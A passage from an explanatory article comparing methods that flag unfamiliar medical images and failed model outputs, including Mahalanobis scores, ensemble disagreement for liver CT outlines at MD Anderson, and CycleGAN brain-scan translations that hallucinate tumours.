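| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

A is twice as unusual as B by Euclidean distance, but B is more than twice as unusual as A by Mahalanobis distance. Although each of B's features is only one standard deviation from the average, hardly any training image has one of them high and the other low.

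### How the scores ranked

The table shows the AUROC for near-OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues based their ranking on it because they consider these images the most dangerous cases. Residual measures how far an image departs from the training data in the directions in which the training images vary least. ViM combines Residual with the energy score. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network.

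| Method | Tumour tissue | Gallbladder surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Softmax | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

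Methods that use probabilities or logits did better on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but methods that use features did better on the medical images. ViM was the best compromise, with an average of 0.807 on the medical images and 0.721 on ImageNet. A developer who relied on a ranking based on photographs would probably have chosen a poor method for medical images.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and fall into fewer classes, so their features may form tighter clusters. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the tissue and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. They leave this explanation for others to test.

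Feature methods also have a much larger advantage on brain MRI than on surgical or tissue images. Excluding MDSEns, the five methods that use features alone average 0.91 on brain MRI, 0.65 on surgery and 0.61 on tissue. Methods based on probabilities or logits average 0.52, 0.49 and 0.56 respectively, so neither group is good enough on tissue to protect a patient.

The error rates make this plainer. To catch 95% of the near-OOD images, softmax would have to flag about 92% of the suitable ones, averaged over the three domains, and the Mahalanobis distance about 51%. (The paper's text defines its FPR95 the other way round. But there were 251 suitable tissue crops in the test, and the rates for the individual tissue collections are all multiples of 1/251, so they must be shares of suitable images.)

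### Why confidence can stay high

Softmax and energy rely on the classifier being less confident on unfamiliar images, but sometimes it is more confident. When the surgery classifier reported a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in ordinary test frames and 94% in frames of robotic surgery on pigs, which show instruments that were not in its training data.

Ulmer and colleagues traced similar overconfidence about intensive care patients to the boundary that a classifier draws between its classes. With two classes, the final layer computes the log-odds as w · z + b, a linear function of the features z. If b is zero and a typical training image has log-odds of 2, the classifier's confidence is 88%. An image whose features point in the same direction but are three times as large has log-odds of 6 and a confidence of 99.8%. At ten times the size, the confidence differs from 100% by about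 two parts in a billion. The energy score shares this weakness, since large logits make an image look more familiar. Another fault of softmax is that its probabilities must add up to 1 even when none of the classes is right.

The logits also leave out much of what the features contain. On the robotic instruments, softmax had an AUROC of 0.346 and energy 0.144, both far worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.948 using the same network's features, so the features contained the information needed to recognise the frames as unfamiliar.

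The nearest-neighbour distance scored only 0.409 there, which is surprising for a method that also uses features. The number of features may explain it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even two ordinary frames lie some way apart. Suppose the usual distance to a neighbour is 10, and a robotic instrument adds a step of 2 in a direction where the training frames barely vary. The distance rises only to √(10² + 2²), or 10.2, which is too small a change to stand out from the ordinary differences between frames. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, the Mahalanobis distance counts the same step as 20 standard deviations. Residual, which uses only the directions with the least variation, scored 0.955 on these frames, which fits this explanation.

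### New diseases and new scanners

MDSEns ranks first by a wide margin, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It sets its layer weights using example images, including unsuitable ones. It also uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and these change with the scanner and the stain.

Five of the seven near-OOD collections of tissue images combine a different cancer with a different scanner or stain, and MDSEns scored at least 0.989 on all of them. The other two show different cancers recorded with the same equipment and stain as the training images, and there it scored 0.715 and 0.738. It scored 0.986 and 0.998 on images of the original cancer from other scanners. MDSEns therefore detects a change of scanner much better than it detects an unfamiliar tumour.

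The brain results may have the same weakness. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.947 for strokes and 0.938 for gliomas, but it also reached 0.926 for scans whose only difference was that they came from a scanner left out of the training data. The stroke and glioma scans come from other collections, made with other equipment, so a detector could have flagged many of them without responding to the disease.

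How developers divide the data can also distort a result. Softmax had an AUROC of 0.238 on surgery frames with medium smoke, so the classifier was usually more confident about smoky frames than clear ones. But the clear test frames all came from one operation that the classifier had not seen in training, while four of the five operations that supplied the smoky test frames had also supplied training frames. The classifier may simply have been more confident about familiar operations.

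The shifts a hospital sees will differ from those in OpenMIBOOD, and so will their proportions. The surgery benchmark has 427 suitable test frames, while the shifted collections average about 25,000 images each. In clinical use, suitable images outnumber shifted ones. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the methods on a held-back part of the same near-OOD collections that they used for testing, which is impossible for a problem nobody has foreseen. A department that wants to know how a detector handles its new scanner software, or patients with metal clips from earlier surgery, has to test it on those cases.

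### Easy images to reject and hard ones

Some kinds of unsuitable input can be detected without a neural network. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, compares two ways of separating fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, from other images such as chest X-rays and skin photographs. One computes 39 simple measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to a collection of decision trees. The other uses a standard deep network, and both reached an AUROC of 1.000.

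At the lowest resolution, the simple method was right on 99.9% of the external test images and took 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for the network on the same type of processor. Most of that gap comes from reloading the network for each image. A clinic would keep it loaded, and the remaining steps took 10 milliseconds for the network and 16 for the simple method. Speed therefore matters less to the choice between them than how easily an engineer can see why the simple method rejected an image.

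Both methods learned from examples of other images, so the test measures how well they sort known kinds of input, not how well they detect unforeseen ones. Two of the four external collections, one of skin photographs and one of bowel endoscopy, also appear in the list of training collections. Such a method could still remove the obvious cases first, as the histogram test did in the MOOD entry.

Unseen diseases remain difficult even for much larger models. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested models trained on pairs of images and captions. Such a model converts an image into a vector v and each candidate description, such as "a fundus image showing diabetic retinopathy", into a vector tⱼ. It chooses the description with the highest cosine similarity,

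sⱼ = v · tⱼ ÷ (‖v‖ ‖tⱼ‖).

A common detection method, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to these similarities and treats a low top value as suspicious:

s = −maxⱼ [exp(sⱼ/τ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)],

where τ is a scaling constant, not a threshold. Because this is the softmax score with similarities in place of logits, it too has no option for an image that matches none of the descriptions.

In the retina test, the known labels were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy, and the unseen diseases were glaucoma and macular degeneration. The images with changed imaging were ultra-wide-field pictures of the known conditions. The tests on chest X-rays and lung tissue followed the same pattern. Ju and colleagues also tried layered descriptions, which add details such as anatomy and lesion shape.

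| Model | Descriptions | Unseen disease | Changed imaging | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (retina) | Plain | 0.539 | 0.424 | 0.764 |
| FLAIR (retina) | Layered | 0.667 | 0.877 | 0.824 |
| UniMedCLIP (chest X-ray) | Plain | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.629 |
| UniMedCLIP (chest X-ray) | Layered | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.351 |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | Plain | 0.559 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | Layered | 0.630 | 0.375 | 0.593 |

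With plain descriptions, the AUROC for unseen diseases was barely above chance in all three fields. Layered descriptions and fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled images per class each improved it, and using both gave AUROCs between 0.695 and 0.779.

The results for everyday photographs are stranger, because a person would reject such images at a glance. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models put nearly all photographs into a single medical class with high confidence, and in one configuration UniMedCLIP's AUROC fell to about 0.13. Meta CLIP, a general model that could not classify the medical images, detected the photographs with an AUROC of 0.99, but no method was best for every kind of shift.

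### Asking a physician about one case in twenty

A detector could also improve after installation through feedback from the clinicians who use it. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sends at most 5% of cases to a physician and uses the answers to correct the scores of later cases. It works on top of an existing detector and requires no retraining.

Cases arrive one at a time, and the existing detector gives each a score s, where higher scores mean more familiar cases. The system keeps all past scores and finds the threshold that best divides them into a low group and a high group. It asks the physician about cases just above this threshold, because the detector would narrowly accept them. The physician gives a diagnosis or says whether the case is within the model's intended use, and the system stores the case's features as an example of a suitable or unsuitable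 input.

For every new case, the system looks up the most similar stored example of each kind and computes

corrected score = s + 0.08 × (δ + H).

Here δ is the similarity to the closest suitable example minus the similarity to the closest unsuitable one. H is 0 if both similarities are below 0.8. Otherwise, it is +1 if the suitable example is closer and −1 if the unsuitable one is. If a new case has a similarity of 0.70 to the closest suitable example and 0.90 to the closest unsuitable one, its score falls by 0.08 × 1.2, or 0.096. If the similarity to the unsuitable example were only 0.75, the score would fall by 0.004.

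Ye and colleagues tested the system on two collections of skin images (ISIC-4 and Skin-40) and two of stained tissue (NCT-CRC and BreakHis), leaving some disease or tissue classes out of training. They combined the system with OODD, a detector that adapts to incoming cases.

| Collection | FPR95, OODD alone | FPR95 with CHILD | AUROC, OODD alone | AUROC with CHILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 | 85.4% | 67.7% | 0.714 | 0.821 |
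| Skin-40 | 75.7% | 73.7% | 0.749 | 0.762 |
| NCT-CRC | 51.3% | 22.4% | 0.837 | 0.940 |
| BreakHis | 78.1% | 77.2% | 0.722 | 0.751 |

On average, FPR95 fell from 72.63% to 60.26%, and AUROC rose from 75.53% to 81.85%. ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC account for about 94% of the fall in FPR95, and it barely changed on the other two collections. The paper does not define FPR95, but a rate of 60% is poor whether it means that six in ten suitable cases would be falsely flagged or that six in ten unsuitable ones would pass.

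The answers contributed far more than the choice of cases to ask about. When Ye and colleagues chose the 5% of cases at random, the averages were 62.5% and 0.814, close to those of the full system. Replacing the answers with the system's own guesses gave averages of 70.4% and 0.761.

However, the test used the benchmark's labels in place of physicians, so every answer was correct and immediate. A real diagnosis may need a biopsy and take days. It may also be wrong, and the system would then push the scores of similar cases in the wrong direction until someone corrected the stored example. The system would also have few examples of rare problems to compare with. If 1% of 10,000 cases are unsuitable, a random 5% sample of 500 cases would contain only about five of them. Targeted questions might find more, but only if the existing detector already gives such cases borderline scores.

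### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar images

None of these benchmarks scores a detector on whether the model's answer was wrong. The bowel polyp images in OpenMIBOOD are the clearest example. Softmax scored 0.285 on them, a bad failure by the benchmark's measure, because the surgery classifier was very sure that many of them contained no instrument. But 990 of the 1,000 polyp images have no instrument, so that answer is correct for them. The classifier may well be right about the medium-smoke frames too, since Gutbrod and colleagues put a frame in that group only if the instrument was still clearly distinguishable. Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center instead judged similar scores by whether a deployed model had outlined the liver badly.

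Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested error detection directly. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both models on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of reported findings were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

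The study asked whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, could reveal these errors. Developers often show such maps to doctors in the hope that they will notice when a model has looked in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues turned this idea into a number:

E = share of the highlighting that lies in the chest region ÷ share of the image that the chest region covers.

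If 90% of the highlighting falls in a region that covers 60% of the image, E is 1.5. A value of 1 means the highlighting is no more concentrated on the chest than it would be by chance.

Adding E to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUROC for the convolutional network by 0.023. At the NIH, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were associated with fewer errors, so the same rule made the detector's predictions worse.

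The final layer of this kind of convolutional network averages a grid of features and computes the class score from that average. The map's values, before software removes the negative ones, therefore average to the class score minus a constant, so the map is not independent evidence. It shows where the evidence lies, but strong evidence for a false finding usually lies in the chest too.

The model's confidence was a better but still modest guide to errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between the model's output and the threshold for reporting a finding. Among reported findings, it separated correct from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. This agrees with Bernhardt and colleagues' results on ordinary test images.

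The reporting thresholds did not transfer. With the same threshold, the convolutional network found 42% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that a hospital retune thresholds on its own patients before using a model. In Hanoi, discarding the less confident half of the convolutional network's reported findings cut the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

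## Catching failed liver outlines at MD Anderson Cancer Center

Researchers at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston have worked for several years on detecting when a model fails, not just when its input is unfamiliar. Their models outline the liver on CT and MRI scans. Doctors use the outlines to plan radiotherapy, measure the liver before surgery and check that a treatment has destroyed a tumour and enough of the tissue around it.

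*Automated Contouring of Contrast and Noncontrast Computed Tomography Liver Images* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presented an early model for outlining the liver on CT scans. In testing, 96% of its outlines were clinically acceptable, and most were preferable to hand-drawn ones. It did badly on two scans, which involved a stent (a tube that holds a duct or vessel open) and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). Its training scans had contained neither.

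A clinician normally reviews each automatic outline to catch errors before they affect treatment. But after approving dozens of good outlines in a row, the clinician may stop looking closely, which is known as automation bias. The MD Anderson researchers wanted a warning on the few outlines most likely to be wrong.

### 98,304 features and 337 scans

Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, first applied the Mahalanobis distance to a model that outlines the liver on MRI. A segmentation network like this one compresses the scan into a smaller set of features, called the bottleneck, and then expands these into an outline. The bottleneck still had 98,304 numbers per scan. The inverse covariance matrix took 72 minutes to compute and 75.5 gigabytes to store, and the resulting score had an AUROC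 of 0.51.

The distances suggest why. The training scans had an average distance of about 1,200, while new scans averaged about 1.5 billion, whether the model had outlined them well or badly. The 337 training scans can vary in at most 336 independent directions, so they do not vary at all in the other 98,000 or so. Any new scan will differ slightly from them in some of those directions, and the formula hugely magnifies those differences.

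Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this by keeping only the directions in which the training scans vary most. Keeping two of them raised the AUROC to 0.90. Residual did well in OpenMIBOOD by doing the reverse, using the directions with the least variation. But it needs enough training images to identify those directions, and 337 scans are far too few for 98,304 features.

The test set contained 27 scans. Woodland and colleagues counted a scan as out-of-distribution if the model's outline had a Dice score below 0.95, so despite the name, they were testing failure detection.

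### Different winners for different liver models

In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on three more liver models and compared more scores. Two of the new models used nnU-Net, a framework that automatically configures a segmentation network to suit its training data. The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad outlines.

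| Model and test scans | Bad outlines | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, reduced features | Nearest neighbours | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI transformer, MD Anderson | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI transformer, Houston Methodist | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI nnU-Net, Houston Methodist | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT nnU-Net, mostly MD Anderson | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

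Reducing the features helped every time. The softmax score did best on the two test sets from MD Anderson, but it did little better than guessing, or worse, on the scans from Houston Methodist Hospital. Woodland and colleagues conclude that the best method may depend on the task.

Some of these figures are fragile. The 0.98 in the third row depends on only three good outlines. In the second row, only one outline reached a Dice score of 0.95, so the researchers lowered the limit to 0.80. They also reported each method's result at the setting that gave the highest AUROC on the test scans, but a hospital could not choose its setting that way in advance.

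The feature distances were also higher for unusual patients. Six of the 27 MRI scans in the first row came from one patient with a large tumour and missing liver segments. All six had noticeably higher distances than the rest, although the quality of their outlines varied widely.

Two methods that require special training did well on the same 27 scans. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outline changes, had an AUROC of 1.00. An ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of 0.96.

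The CT model matters most because it appears to be the one that MD Anderson later deployed. No score exceeded 0.72 on this model. The definition of a bad outline may be part of the difficulty. The model's Dice scores averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so most of the 22 bad outlines must have scored just below 0.95, and a clinician might have accepted many of them.

### Locating needles and fluid with StyleGAN2

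A feature distance is a single number, so it cannot show a clinician what is odd about a scan. In 2025, researchers at MD Anderson tested whether a generative model could show this. They trained StyleGAN2, a type of GAN, on about 137,000 slices of abdominal CT. StyleGAN2 generates a slice from a latent vector, which is a list of numbers. One network converts the vector into style values. These control each layer of a second network, which builds up the image from 4 by 4 to 512 by 512 pixels.

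The software reconstructs a patient's slice as AnoGAN did, by searching for a latent vector that produces a close match. At each of 1,000 steps, it uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each number in the vector would alter the mismatch, then adjusts the vector to reduce it. The network stays unchanged.

The researchers did not add an encoder to speed up the search, as f-AnoGAN does, because an encoder receives the anomaly as part of its input and can pass information about it to the reconstruction. However, the search may distort normal tissue while fitting the reconstruction to the anomaly.

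They measured the remaining difference with mean squared error and the Wasserstein distance. Mean squared error compares the images pixel by pixel, while the Wasserstein distance, as they used it, ignores where in the image each value occurs. If the model draws a rib a few pixels out of place, the squared error is large but the Wasserstein distance barely changes. The Wasserstein distance worked better on CT, and squared error worked better on chest X-rays.

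The test used one set of slices showing needles from liver procedures, one showing ascites, and four from other parts of the body. The mean AUROC was 0.86. The four sets from other body parts scored between 0.90 (female pelvis) and 1.00 (brain). If 0.86 is a plain average of the six sets, needles and ascites averaged at most about 0.75. These two sets were harder to detect, and they were also the relevant ones because metal and ascites had caused the early liver model to fail.

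To locate the anomaly, the researchers took the square patch with the largest reconstruction error. When the patch was 128 by 128 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, it contained the needle 70% of the time and ascites 93% of the time, or 81% on average. Ascites can cover much of the abdomen, so a badly placed patch would sometimes contain it by chance. A patch also counted as correct if it contained strong streaks caused by the needle but not the needle. Patches that missed often landed on tumours, calcifications, ribs or the spine.

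In a second experiment, the researchers used chest X-rays to test whether the method could keep unsuitable images out of a research archive. It averaged 0.82 and was better at detecting additions than omissions. Plain images were a problem for this method too, and it scored only 0.63 on images with no anatomy, partly because the model could reproduce an all-black picture.

The range of images that counted as normal also differed between the reconstruction model and the liver model. The researchers selected test slices because they clearly showed a needle or ascites, not because a liver model had failed on them. But the training scans for the later CT model included needles, stents and surgical clips, so that model may correctly outline the liver in a scan with a needle that StyleGAN2 cannot reproduce. The researchers suggest using the reconstruction to explain why another detector flagged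 a scan, but they say it is not yet suitable for clinical use.

### Comparing five outlines of the same liver

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues tested failure detection on the deployed CT model in a June 2026 preprint, *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. Their best method compares the outlines produced by five nnU-Net models. The nnU-Net framework divides the training scans into five parts and trains five models, each of which leaves out a different part. For a new patient, the software already runs all five and averages their predictions, so comparing their separate outlines adds only a little computation.

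Five outlines make ten pairs. An earlier method, pairwise Dice, averages the Dice scores of the ten pairs and flags the scan if the average is low. Bennett and colleagues replaced the ordinary Dice score with the surface Dice score, which compares only the boundaries:

surface Dice(A, B) = (points on A's surface within 2 mm of B's + points on B's surface within 2 mm of A's) ÷ (all points on both surfaces)

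The suspicion score is 1 minus the average over the ten pairs.

A simplified example shows why this may work better. Suppose two models outline a spherical liver of 1.5 litres. In one case, the second outline lies 1 mm inside the first everywhere, which would hardly matter to a clinician. In the other, the second outline omits a piece about 1 cm deep and 30 square centimetres in area, which someone would have to redraw.

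| Difference between the outlines | Dice | Surface Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm everywhere | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Missing piece | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The ordinary Dice score is worse for the harmless difference, a thin layer over the whole liver, than for the missing piece, because the layer has more volume. The surface score ranks the two correctly.

Both scores depend on the five models making different mistakes. Any two models share three-fifths of the whole training set, so all five could miss the same piece of an unusual liver and still agree almost perfectly. The ensembles that Ulmer and colleagues tested on intensive care patients had this problem of agreeing on mistakes, and only a test on real failures could show whether the liver models had it too.

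### The test on 500 patients

Bennett and colleagues started with all 17,911 liver-protocol CT scans that MD Anderson acquired from July to December 2024. They removed unsuitable scans, such as those showing only part of the liver, then drew one scan from each of 400 patients for validation and one from each of another 400 patients for the internal test. The external test used scans of 100 patients from 69 sites in seven countries. These were ordinary clinical scans, not selected for particular diseases or altered to add faults.

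These scans had no reference outlines, so readers judged the model's outlines directly. For the validation scans, one radiologist with seven years' experience counted an outline as a failure if it needed edits on at least 10% of the liver slices. For the test scans, the same radiologist, a second radiologist and a postdoctoral researcher in interventional radiology each scored the outlines from 1 to 5. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of them scored it 3 or lower.

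The readers found 52 failures among the validation scans, 13 in the internal test, and 5 in the external test. The most common fault was an outline that left out part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved multiple cysts or metastases, a distended stomach, or an earlier procedure to block part of the liver's blood supply.

Six methods then scored every scan. Three used the model's output probabilities: the softmax score, the energy score and temperature scaling, which rescales the logits before applying softmax. The other three used disagreement among the five models. The counts below can be calculated from the sensitivities and specificities that Bennett and colleagues published.

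| Method | Internal: failures caught, of 13 | Internal: false flags, of 387 | Internal AUROC | External: failures caught, of 5 | External: false flags, of 95 | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7 | 77 | 0.64 | 2 | 46 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0.55 | 0 | 38 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 | 15 | 0.56 | 1 | 16 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 10 | 143 | 0.78 | 5 | 44 | 0.97 |
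| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 89 | 0.91 | 5 | 23 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 | 46 | 0.97 | 5 | 22 | 1.00 |

Pairwise surface Dice caught all 18 failures, so the models evidently disagreed with one another when they failed. Softmax confidence caught only half of them, and it had also been unreliable on chest X-rays from other hospitals. The study did not test the feature distances that the same group had worked on earlier, so it is unclear how those would have performed on these scans.

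### One right flag in five

The best method raised 59 flags in the internal test, and 13 of them (22%) were right. In the external test, 5 of 27 flags (19%) were right. A clinician who checked every flag would find a good outline about four times out of five.

That rate is tolerable if the alternative is to inspect every outline. A research team that needed outlines for 400 MD Anderson patients could check 59 and leave 341, and in this test none of the 341 was a failure. The benefit is less certain in treatment planning, where a clinician reviews every outline anyway. Flagging would have to lead clinicians to look harder at the right scans, without them learning to dismiss the flags or skim the unflagged scans. The study was retrospective and nobody received a warning, so it cannot show how clinicians would react.

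The check also falsely flagged 23% of good outlines on outside scans, compared with 12% at MD Anderson. These extra false flags came from the threshold rather than the ranking. With 5 failures and 95 good outlines, an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 means that at most about two good outlines scored above any failed one. A higher threshold would therefore have caught the same five failures with about two false flags instead of 22, but nobody could have chosen it beforehand without knowing the failures' scores.

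### Eighteen failures and three readers

The check caught all 18 failures, which is encouraging but leaves considerable doubt about its true sensitivity. A check that catches 85% of failures in the long run would still catch 18 in a row about one time in twenty. Bennett and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00, but they calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own test scans. Since the check had caught every failure in that set, no sample could contain a miss. They acknowledge that the small number of failures limited their statistical power. Pairwise Dice caught 16 of the 18, and the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

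The result also depends on who judges the outlines. The radiologist with seven years' experience judged 10% of the internal outlines (about 40 scans) and 12% of the external ones (about 12) to be failures, while the majority vote counted only 13 and 5. Many outlines that this radiologist would have sent back for major editing therefore counted as good, and some of the "false" flags may have been on those outlines.

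The validation results suggest that the check does less well by the stricter standard. Bennett and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For pairwise surface Dice, J was 0.64 on the validation scans, where only that radiologist had judged the outlines, and 0.88 in the internal test. A threshold normally performs slightly worse on new data than on the data used to choose it, so the improvement probably means that the majority-vote failures in the internal test were more obvious. If the specificity on the validation scans was also 88%, the sensitivity was 76%, and the check missed about 12 of the 52 failures the radiologist identified.

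### Choosing a threshold when failures are rare

The software used a pairwise surface Dice threshold of 0.0033, which means it flagged a scan if the five models disagreed, on average, about more than 0.33% of the liver's surface. Finding this threshold required a radiologist to review 400 outlines.

That review produced 52 failures because the radiologist was strict. Someone would have to review 1,600 outlines to find as many at the internal test's failure rate of 13 in 400. This takes longer as the model improves. Bennett and colleagues warn that a threshold may also stop working when developers update the model, in which case the search for failures has to start again. A new version whose five models agree more closely could produce bad outlines that all score below 0.0033.

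Maximising J also weighs missed failures against false flags in a ratio that nobody chose on clinical grounds. The validation set has 52 failures and 348 good outlines, so catching one more failure raises J as much as avoiding about seven false flags. A radiotherapy department might accept far more than seven false flags to catch one bad outline, while a research team measuring average liver volume might accept fewer.

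Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Loop*, describe an alternative that requires no known failures. At the Mayo Clinic, they used disagreement among five nnU-Net models to check outlines of kidneys and kidney tumours. They set the threshold from published figures on how closely human experts agree. For CT the threshold was a Dice score of 0.90, and the software flagged a scan if the median of the ten pairwise scores between models was lower.

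On 50 scans from the Mayo Clinic's own collection, the detector flagged 8. Those had an average Dice score of 0.52 against the experts' outlines, compared with 0.91 for the rest. On a public collection with generally smaller tumours, it flagged 122 of 300 scans, which averaged 0.37, compared with 0.89 for the rest.

Human agreement is a reasonable standard for a tumour with an uncertain edge, but it requires figures from a comparable task. For MRI, Gottlich and colleagues averaged two values from a study of 17 patients with Wilms tumour, which mainly affects children, although the patients in their own MRI collection had an average age of 59. The method would also work poorly for the MD Anderson model. That model's threshold for pairwise Dice corresponded to an average agreement of 0.993, so a limit of 0.90 would probably let most failed liver outlines pass.

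### Training on the outliers that developers expect

Developers who can predict what will go wrong can also show the detector examples of it. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) did this at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*. Their detector, RF-Deep, protects a model that outlines lung tumours on CT. It is meant to catch scans of other body parts that a computer system has misrouted, and chest scans showing other diseases that can look like tumours.

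The lung model first outlines any region it classifies as a tumour. RF-Deep then cuts out four overlapping blocks around the outline, extracts the model's internal features for each block and passes them to a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that vote on whether the scan is suitable. It averages the forest's outputs over the blocks to score the scan. Training the forest on 20 scans labelled suitable and 20 labelled unsuitable was enough for good results. The check adds at most about half a second to an 18-second process.

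Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also trained the forest on three kinds of unsuitable scan and tested it on a fourth, to see how it handles unexpected outliers. The table compares the forest's AUROCs with those of a Mahalanobis distance, which is computed on the same model's features but uses no examples of unsuitable scans.

| Unsuitable scans | Mahalanobis distance | Forest trained on this kind | Forest trained only on other kinds |
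|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs | 0.873 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
| Chest scans of COVID-negative patients | 0.845 | 0.933 | 0.910 |
| Kidney cancer | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The forest still did better than the Mahalanobis distance on kinds of scan that were missing from its training data, but it made more errors than when it had trained on similar scans. With the threshold set so that 95% of lung cancer scans passed, the share of COVID-negative scans that also passed rose from 26% to 43%.

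The forest reached 0.947 on chest scans of COVID-positive patients and 0.973 on scans of breast cancer patients, two further collections not used in training. These are good results, but the outliers were not very surprising, because the training data already included COVID-negative chest scans from the same archive and both new collections showed the chest.

The detector did much worse on small outlines. When the lung model had marked less than about 4 cubic centimetres as tumour, the general version of the detector, which averages several forests, wrongly accepted 69% of the scans with blood clots, compared with 6% for a forest trained specifically on blood clots. There was no specific forest for the two collections absent from training, and the detector accepted 64% of the small COVID-positive cases and 9 of the 13 small breast cancer cases. Small false tumours are also the easiest for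 a clinician to mistake for real ones.

Unexpected variation among suitable patients causes the opposite error, in which the detector rejects scans it should accept. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan excluded from training all the lung cancer scans made with one group of reconstruction settings, which control how sharp a CT image looks. The detector then rejected about 43% of the scans made with those settings, although they showed the disease that the model was built for. The researchers attribute this to other differences that accompany the settings. Whatever the cause, a routine change of protocol at the hospital could produce many false flags.

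RF-Deep also does not check for bad outlines on suitable scans. If a patient has lung cancer and the model outlines only half the tumour, RF-Deep should accept the scan. Most of the failed liver outlines at MD Anderson were of this kind, because the patients belonged to the group the model was meant to serve.

A list of expected outliers can quickly become outdated. For the liver models, a forest trained after the first study would have learned from stents and ascites. By the 2026 test, the model's training data included stents, and readers found failures involving enlarged left lobes, cysts, metastases and distended stomachs. Disagreement among the five models detected these failures without examples of each cause, though someone still had to find 52 failed outlines to set the threshold.

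## Synthetic contrast CT: checking a model that generates images

A clinician who doubts a model's outline of the liver can compare it with the underlying scan. Checking is harder when the model's output is itself a scan. Some medical models turn one kind of MRI into another or rebuild an image from fewer measurements, and others predict how a plain CT would look with an injected contrast agent. A doctor may read the result as though a scanner had recorded it.

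An input check protects such a model from unfamiliar scans. But the model can also generate the wrong anatomy from a familiar scan, and a detector of odd-looking images may miss the error because the model is trained to produce normal-looking output.

### Tumours removed and added

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained models to convert FLAIR brain scans into T1-weighted ones. One type was a CycleGAN, which learns from a collection of each kind of scan and doesn't need pairs from the same patient. Its generator learns to make scans that a discriminator cannot tell from real T1-weighted ones. Another network converts each result back, and training penalises any difference from the original FLAIR scan.

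The researchers trained 11 models, raising the share of T1-weighted training scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. For every model, half of the FLAIR training scans showed tumours. The model trained only on healthy T1-weighted scans removed tumours, and the one trained only on T1-weighted scans with tumours added them to healthy brains. Converting the scan back did not prevent this, because the generator can encode the information needed for the return conversion without showing a tumour.

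An input check would have correctly passed the tumour scans, because half of the model's training inputs looked like them. An output check would have passed the tumour-free results because they resembled the healthy T1-weighted scans in the training data. The discriminator is itself a detector of odd-looking images, and the generator had learned to produce images that it accepted.

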